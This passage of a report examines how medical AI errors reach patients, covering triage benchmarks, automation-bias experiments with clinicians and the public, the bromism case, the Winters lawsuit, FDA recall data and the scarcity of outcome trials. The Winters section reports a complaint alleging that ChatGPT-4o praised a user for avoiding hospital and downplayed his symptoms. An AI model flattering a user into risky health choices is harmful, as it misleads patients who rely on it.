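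Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found that 60% of the free answers in their replication were conditional, such as "go now if your glucose is above 250". They consider this a sensible first turn in a conversation, while Hua and colleagues consider such mixtures hard for a layperson to act on. Vignettes can't show which view is right, because that depends on what people do after they read the answer.

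Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to warn them of a wrong answer. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and for the same vignette, higher confidence didn't predict a better answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same problem in mental health cases, where the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

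### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

Triage tests cover only how urgently a patient needs care. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined the whole plan for the patient in *First, do NOHARM*. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a real patient. They altered details so nobody could identify the patients.

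For each case, the team collected a wide range of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. A rating of 7 or more meant that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out counted as an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less meant that the doctor should avoid the action, so recommending it counted as an error of commission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

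For a simple urinary infection, for example, a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids or sending the patient to an emergency department would count against the model.

The latest version of the study covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice contained at least one error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

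Every system did better than doing nothing. That comparison is useful where a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it is a low standard for a patient who already has a doctor. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which physicians did better with an AI assistant than without one. No patient received any of these plans, so the study measured only potential harm.

The scoring probably overstates omissions. Wu and colleagues describe the program that did the marking as very strict. If a plan implied a step without stating it, the program often recorded the step as missing. Many of the missing steps concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take care of without being told. However, the program agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

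Automated marking needs checking because models can score the same answers very differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score the same medical answers for several kinds of harm. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, while another's scores for false or missing information were less than half of it. A study that used either model alone would have reported a very different amount of harm from the panel's average.

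Omissions are errors, possibly serious ones, but they are not evidence of a spurious correlation. NOHARM's 1,000 altered cases do bear on whether models rely on such correlations. For each original case, specialists picked ten changes that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases.

This shows that details which should have been irrelevant affected the plans, but not which details mattered or whether any of them led the models towards a particular mistake. A model might connect the extra illness with the wrong treatment, which would be a spurious correlation. Or it might use part of its answer to address the extra illness and leave out a test, which would be another omission. An older study by Schmidt and colleagues, cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, is similarly ambiguous. Diagnostic accuracy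 fell by 21% on average when the researchers added distracting medical details and disruptive behaviour by the patient.

### Retrieval tools and teams of models

The four clinical tools in NOHARM use retrieval, meaning they search medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on what they find. They made the fewest severe errors, and irrelevant changes to the case affected them less than they affected the general-purpose models. Retrieval may help with both problems because a guideline lists the steps for a condition whatever else is in the patient's history.

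The comparison doesn't prove that retrieval made the difference, because the companies behind these tools have probably also written careful instructions for them. When Wu's team added a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, as one would expect if the tools already had suitable instructions. The team also tested several clinical products by hand on some of the cases, as a doctor would use them. Where it could compare the two methods, the products scored lower by hand than through the automated connection used in the main test.

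Another remedy is to have models check their own or each other's work. Wu and colleagues tried three arrangements: one model revised its own plan, a second model revised the first model's plan, or one model combined several independent plans. Some of these teams beat the best single model, but only when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own plan or one by another model from the same company, presumably because different companies' models omit different things.

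Review works well for omissions, since a reviewer can add a missing blood test. It should work much less well when a cue misleads every model in the same way. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with each other more than with the correct level of urgency. When the researchers took a majority vote of the models on the conversations written by clinicians, its accuracy fell after the opening complaint and did not recover as more evidence arrived.

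The newest general-purpose models in these experiments include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and models released in late 2026 may do better. A hospital or developer could check this fairly easily by repeating Srirag's test on a new model. The test involves deleting the middle of the conversation, where the vital signs are, and seeing whether the advice changes.

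## Experiments on whether doctors and patients catch the errors

Developers usually expect a person to catch a wrong output before it harms a patient. A radiologist also looks at the X-ray, a nurse can question a sepsis alert, and someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can still call a doctor. This safeguard fails if the person accepts the output without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

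The review describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each image came with a rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The product was simulated and had a high error rate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

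### A model that took old age for pneumonia

Most of the errors described in this report are systematic, meaning that a model gets the same kind of patient wrong each time. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately biased models to test whether clinicians would notice such errors. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older (Medical Xpress, 2023).

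The study recruited 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They read short cases about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map over the X-ray that was meant to explain the prediction.

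Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. McKnight's Senior Living and Physician's Weekly (2023) give the changes from that baseline.

| Percentage points gained or lost | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A fall of 11.3 points is roughly one extra wrong diagnosis in every nine. The fall appeared to be about two points smaller with the heat maps, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

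The biased models also lowered accuracy by more than the sound models raised it. If the effects in the table held in a hospital, predictions without heat maps would do as much good as harm only if the model was sound for about four patients for every one it was biased against. With heat maps, the ratio would be about two to one. This calculation treats all wrong diagnoses as equally bad, and nobody knows how many products on sale are as biased as these models. Clinicians may also be less careful in a survey than with a real patient.

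### Why the heat map did not help

The heat maps did contain a clue, because for the model biased by age they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In an example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the bright areas were outside the lungs.

A heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the model, so the clinician has to work out what the model is using there. A doctor who sees a bright patch on a bone can infer that the model is using age only if they know that models take shortcuts and think of age as a possible one.

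The bias is also hard to see in a single patient, because pneumonia is a believable diagnosis for an 84-year-old who is struggling to breathe. Someone who compared the predictions for a hundred patients would notice that the model predicted pneumonia for everyone over 80, but a doctor on a ward sees one prediction at a time. A readable model of the kind that exposed the asthma pattern avoids this difficulty, because its age curve would show the jump at 80 for all patients at once.

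Even when the model is sound, heat maps may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also had heat maps, which was not a significant further gain.

### Doctors who left out good advice

Jabbour's clinicians trusted bad predictions too much. Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in a randomised experiment that used the cases from their NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine, and each wrote plans for six patients, two under each of three conditions:

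- with conventional resources, including internet search but no AI tools;
- with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the team's tests at the time;
- with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products for doctors.

The researchers scored these plans the same way they had scored the models' plans. A plan scored high if it included most of the appropriate actions and few inappropriate ones. Actions where a mistake could cause severe harm counted more toward the score.

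Physicians scored higher under both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gains were modest, partly because many physicians hardly used the AI. Only 72 of the 101 sent the study's chatbot any messages, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. The difference in scores was larger between plans written with AI and plans written without it than between the assigned conditions. But physicians chose when to use AI, so the cases or the doctors may have differed in other ways.

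Physicians who did consult GPT-5.4 often left appropriate suggestions out of their plans, and assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians also had good ideas of their own. When the researchers added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to a physician's plan, the combined plan scored higher than either the physician or the model.

The scoring may exaggerate the models' lead. Eight LLMs generated the list of possible actions, which physicians then condensed and rated, so a sensible step that no model had suggested probably received no points. The marking program was also strict about unstated steps, which may have lowered the doctors' scores. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, with a similar pattern. The 50 physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with an LLM and 74%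 without. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

### Overriding the machine is also a source of error

The problems in the two experiments seem to need opposite remedies. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would have helped Jabbour's clinicians but might have led Wu's physicians to ignore even more good advice.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor checks every answer and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, but also rejects 22 of the 90 right ones. The final decision is right for 76 patients (8 plus 68), while following the model every time would have been right for 90. With yes-or-no advice, overriding the model improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers were wrong.

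A good average alone isn't enough reason for doctors to defer to a model. The 10 wrong answers may include one that leads to an asthmatic dying at home, while the 22 needless overrides might mostly lead to an extra blood test. A biased model also concentrates its errors in one group of patients, who don't benefit from its accuracy for everyone else. But a study of human checks has to count both the errors people caught and the good advice they rejected, and Jabbour's experiment and Wu's each mainly measured only one of these.

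### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients at home know less than doctors, so they are less able to check an answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

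The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
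|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone: chose the correct level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants did far worse than the models they used. In every LLM group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the correct level of care. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the LLM groups, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

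Information got lost in both directions between the participants and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when they were tested alone, partly because people didn't tell them enough. Bean's team read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. One participant followed the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

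Some of the models' own mistakes would have been very hard for a layperson to catch. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room, with nothing in the answer to indicate that this advice was wrong. In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia".

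These models were from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher alone, but it is less certain that people would do better with them. More recent tests by Hua and colleagues found that chatbots still usually gave advice when they should have asked for more information. Bean's participants were also not ill. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to type carefully. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs patient-safety work in San Francisco, points out in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians are trained to diagnose from incomplete information, whereas the models in this study did well only when someone else had already put the relevant details together.

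Developers can't get around this by having a second LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

Selective prediction is meant to protect people from wrong AI advice by hiding outputs flagged as likely to be wrong, which leaves the clinician to decide alone. Simulations of this method assume that clinicians will then act as if the AI did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and real cases of acute respiratory failure in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

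Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. About half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the software replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses for which the software would have hidden the score.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
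|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the incorrect scores stopped the overtreatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error, since a patient with pneumonia who doesn't get antibiotics can quickly get worse. The clinicians had confirmed before they started that a hidden score meant the model was giving no opinion. They may still have read it as "probably not", or the visible scores may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

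The test favored the method because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and so hid every wrong one, whereas a real system would miss some. Compared with working without AI, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among those who had not. But the study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group also had more physicians and older people.

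### Warnings, training and a first opinion

Another approach is to show doctors all the advice and tell them how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three LLMs from other families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

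This is the most encouraging of these results, because the warning varied from case to case and could direct attention to the doubtful ones. But planted errors are probably easier for other models to spot than natural ones. And if the models behind the traffic light made the same mistake as the chatbot, as Srirag's triage models often did with each other, the light would still be green. Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of warning together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped.

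All of those physicians had training in AI. A smaller trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that such training may not be enough. It enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half got ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, and half got versions with planted errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

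A third idea is to make clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's output, but there is little evidence that this works. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, and their accuracy went up. Because every student gave an opinion first, the study can't show whether doing so protects against bad advice. Reading the case first is not enough. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians reviewed all of the patient's details before the AI's scores appeared, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy.

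### When a human check works

People can catch an error only if they can see it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look for a collapsed lung on the same X-ray the model used, but a doctor who receives a risk score for a care programme can't see that the score predicts cost. The doctors in Obermeyer's audit corrected only a little of the resulting bias. The project's doctors caught the asthma rule because they saw the rule itself. If they had seen only a low risk score for one patient, they might well have accepted it.

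The person also has to be able to act. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, draw on recent work on oversight to argue that a clinician must not only be present but also have knowledge, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. British transplant doctors had the knowledge to question the liver score but could not override it. People using a chatbot at home can ignore its advice but usually don't know enough to tell when they should.

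Time pressure is the clinical condition that experiments reproduce worst. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and no patients waiting. On a ward, alerts keep coming, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as repeats increased. They also describe a review of 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics that used an LLM. Reviewers judged the LLM's advice actively harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the harmful recommendation appeared in the final record. The clinicians had evidently not removed it, though the record doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

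A hospital that relies on staff to catch AI errors can measure how well they do it. It could run a simulation in which staff have their usual workload and known errors are mixed in with correct outputs, then count how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. If staff miss most of the planted errors, the hospital needs to catch such errors before staff see them.

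## Reports and trials that follow errors to patients

The clinicians who accepted wrong advice in those experiments harmed no patients, because the cases were invented or old. Evidence about actual patients comes from case reports, lawsuits, records of faulty devices and a few studies in working clinics. This evidence suggests that a chatbot's answer contributed to at least one serious poisoning, but nobody yet knows how often such errors hurt people.

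### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and said he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily.

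The man had been eating sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months. He had read that salt was harmful, noticed that all the advice was about reducing sodium, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and he then bought the bromide online. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after he left.

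The poisoning is beyond reasonable doubt, because the doctors measured the bromide and the psychosis improved after he stopped taking it. ChatGPT's role is less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation and acknowledge that they will never know for certain what answer he received. From the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

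If the man got a similar answer, it may have been true of chemistry and dangerous only as advice about food. The doctors think it was probably about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. A model that has learned from writing about chemistry that bromide can replace chloride has learned a pattern that is misleading when applied to food. But without the log, nobody can tell whether the man mentioned his diet. The answer failed to account for the most important fact in his question if he did. Otherwise, it was incomplete, and the idea of eating bromide was his own.

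Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by citing the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness. For *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None made the same mistake, though he thought their answers to health questions left things out. This error may have become less common, but one informal test is weak evidence of that.

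### The Florida lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). This case does have chat logs, and his lawyers quote them at length in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). The account below comes from those lawyers, who also chose the excerpts.

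In June 2025 Winters had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. ChatGPT-4o told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It allegedly said his condition would be serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it praised him for choosing a "physiologically sound path to recovery". On 13 July he reported tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs.

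The complaint suggests two ways the advice could have hurt him. His doctors concluded that the clots formed because he hardly moved for weeks, which would make the advice to rest a cause of the illness. They also said that smaller clots had possibly caused his earlier symptoms. In that case, he was already ill when he asked for help, and the chatbot missed the diagnosis and delayed his treatment.

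Neither explanation rules out other causes. Winters stayed in the recliner largely because he felt faint when he moved, so he might have stayed there without any advice. An emergency crew examined him after the sermon and told him his condition appeared stable, so if he already had clots that day, the crew missed them too.

The chatbot's answer about his groin resembles the behaviour of the triage models that fixed on a patient's first complaint, because it allegedly attributed the new symptom to his long-standing gut and pelvic trouble. The excerpts aren't enough to establish that the earlier conversation led to this answer. Someone with access to the same model could test this by sending the last message on its own and checking whether the advice becomes more urgent.

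OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that newer versions are better at recognising when a user needs a professional (Quartz, 2026). Winters wants damages and has asked the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, which did badly on the asthma vignettes, until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety. No court appears to have ruled on his claims yet.

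Other families have made similar allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a later case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures.

### What a single case can prove

A single case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and, with a measurement as clear as the bromide level, come close to proving what made the patient ill. It is much harder to show what he would have done without the chatbot. He was determined to remove chloride from his diet and might have found bromide through a search engine.

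A handful of cases also can't show how common the harm is. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health each day, so the harm could be very rare, or it could be frequent but rarely traced to a chatbot. The cases that become public are unusual, too. Doctors write up strange illnesses and lawyers take on severe injuries, but nobody publishes a case report about a person who reached hospital in time because a chatbot told them to go.

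### Reports about faulty devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, keeps a public database of problems with them called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report to it, and doctors and others can also choose to. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses.

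The 16% is a share of reports, about 43 of them, and can't be turned into a risk for patients because the database doesn't record how many patients were exposed. Forty-three harmed patients would be about one in 23,000 if doctors had used the devices on a million people, but one in 2.3 million if they had used them on a hundred million. The database also omits unreported harms.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 691 AI devices and found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all involving just 36 of the devices. The other 655 had no reports, which could mean that they are very safe or that nobody noticed or reported their errors. Lin and colleagues point out that under-reporting to MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices, is well documented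 and that the database may miss errors of diagnosis.

They also found that AI devices had fewer reported events and recalls than other devices, such as implants. This is limited evidence that AI devices are safer, because a missed diagnosis is much easier to overlook than a broken implant.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

In a recall, a manufacturer removes a product from the market or corrects it. Lin and colleagues found that 40 of their 691 devices (5.8%) had been recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 (6.3%) had been recalled, and that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 (4.8%) had been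 recalled. The three studies drew on much the same FDA list, so they don't confirm one another independently.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a manufacturer recalling a device were 2.8 times as high when the device had no reported clinical validation, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. The raw figures from Ren and colleagues show a similar pattern.

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
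|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a clinical study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The link became much weaker after statistical adjustment. Devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no effect. Ren and colleagues still present this as a finding because they counted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk.

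The adjustment may have hidden part of a real effect because it accounted for problems already reported with each device. If poor testing lets faults through and the faults lead to recalls, holding the faults constant removes much of the effect of poor testing. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, which is strongly related to recalls in the table. It seems fair to conclude that devices without a published study are recalled more often, for reasons nobody has established. A study before release might catch some faults, or companies that run studies might be more careful in other ways.

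### Why the records seldom name a learned pattern

The last two rows of the table suggest that recalls often involve machinery, and the reasons Lin and colleagues list support this. Manufacturers recalled AI devices because of short battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that caused spots on head scans. About three-quarters of the 113 recalls involved software, but mostly faults that could occur in any program, such as flipped images, lost data and scans sent to the wrong patient's file. A few entries might involve errors by the model itself. One device had "low sensitivity", which delayed diagnosis and treatment, but the entry gives no reason for the missed cases.

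Lee and colleagues classed 109 of 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors. This broad category seems closer to the errors in this report, but a reversed scan or a miscalculated dose can also lead to a wrong diagnosis or measurement without any fault in what the model learned.

Manufacturers' own explanations are no more specific. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. The most common was "software design", at 42%, and in another 23% the company was still investigating. The FDA's data had 42 categories of cause, but none for unrepresentative training data or a badly chosen label. If a manufacturer recalled a pneumothorax detector because it relied on chest drains, the recorded cause would probably be "software design",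 the same as for a program that fails to start.

Some of these errors may also be reported as problems with how people used a device. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the most frequently reported problems concerned usage, including failure to use the software as its manufacturer expected. This category could include a technician pressing the wrong button as well as a hospital using a forecast of deaths under normal care to decide whom to send home.

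Better records would help establish how often harm occurs and what causes it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend counting harms and near misses per exposure and tracking software versions. A hospital that also stored each prediction and what the clinician did next could compare all the patients who got a particular kind of output, including those without a filed report.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

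Studies of AI in working clinics can measure how often errors occur because researchers choose in advance which visits to examine. The Kenyan review found harmful LLM advice in 115 of 1,469 visits and in the final notes of 67. It also found 118 visits (8.0%) in which an existing risk was fully mitigated. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, a later cluster-randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the intervention.

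The two studies measured different things, so the tool could give harmful advice in one visit out of 13 without any visible effect on patients' health. The reviewers judged whether advice was harmful by reading records, and they did not establish that it hurt anyone. Many illnesses in primary care also get better within two weeks even when the treatment is wrong.

The benefits may also have offset the harms. In the review, 118 visits ended with an existing risk removed, while 67 ended with harmful advice in the notes. The difference between these counts doesn't measure the net benefit, because one dangerous prescription could outweigh several minor improvements. But if the benefits and harms roughly balanced, the trial would show no difference.

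The trial could also have missed a small overall harm. Suppose it had two equal groups of about 4,850 patients, and harmful advice reached the notes as often as in the review. In the LLM group, the notes of about 220 patients would then contain harmful advice. If one in 20 of those patients had a treatment failure as a result, there would be 11 extra failures, an increase of 0.2 percentage points. The trial would be very unlikely to detect that increase. If 5% of patients normally have a treatment failure, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points, and wider after allowing for similarities between patients in the same cluster.

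The result is evidence against large harm within two weeks, but it provides little evidence about slower damage, such as from an untreated chronic disease. It also doesn't show that the 115 harmful recommendations did no harm, and a clinic would still have good reason to find out what they had in common. They may have been ordinary mistakes if they were scattered across unrelated complaints, but if they clustered in one type of patient, the model may have learned a misleading pattern.

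### How few devices have been tested on patients' health

Such trials are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
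| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The last row depends on how the team searched. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for the devices. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". The team then classified each registered trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure. They counted deaths, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities as patient outcomes, but not diagnostic accuracy or faster work.

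This method probably missed some trials. An FDA summary supports the decision to authorise a device, so it may not mention a trial that began afterwards. The PubMed search could miss a paper that didn't name the product in the expected way. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't open every summary, that manufacturers may have unpublished studies, and that they didn't search systematically for unregistered ones. The count of three therefore includes only what they found, and "actually tested" in the title is stronger than the method allows.

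Even if the search had missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of devices, so the broader conclusion still holds. Lin and colleagues also found very few such trials in the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three reported patient outcomes. But both teams relied on FDA summaries, so they may have missed some of the same trials. Neither study compared AI with similar devices that don't use it, so outcome trials may be scarce for medical devices in general.

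Most of the registered trials could not have detected the errors that theory predicts, because 28 of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health as their main endpoint. Accuracy can rise while more patients die, as happened in the radiotherapy example.

Research on chatbots and other LLMs has a similar gap. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

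Abulibdeh and colleagues want manufacturers to run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients at several centres after a device is authorised. They also want researchers to decide in advance which groups of patients to analyse separately. Suppose a trial of 2,000 patients had tested the pneumonia model from the invented example, and one patient in 20 had asthma. Each half of the trial would include about 50 asthmatics, of whom two or three would die with intensive care and 10 would die if the model sent them home. Those extra deaths would raise the overall death rate by less than one percentage point. A trial of that size could easily miss such a small increase, so the harm would be visible only if the researchers had planned to count the asthmatics separately.

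## Checks before and after release, and who requires them

Trials that follow patients are slow and rare, so hospitals need cheaper checks that they can run themselves. An invented example shows what each check can detect. A hospital group treats 5,000 patients with heart failure a year and has enough nurses to visit 900 of them at home afterwards. A company offers a risk score to help choose which patients to visit.

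### Questions to ask before any testing

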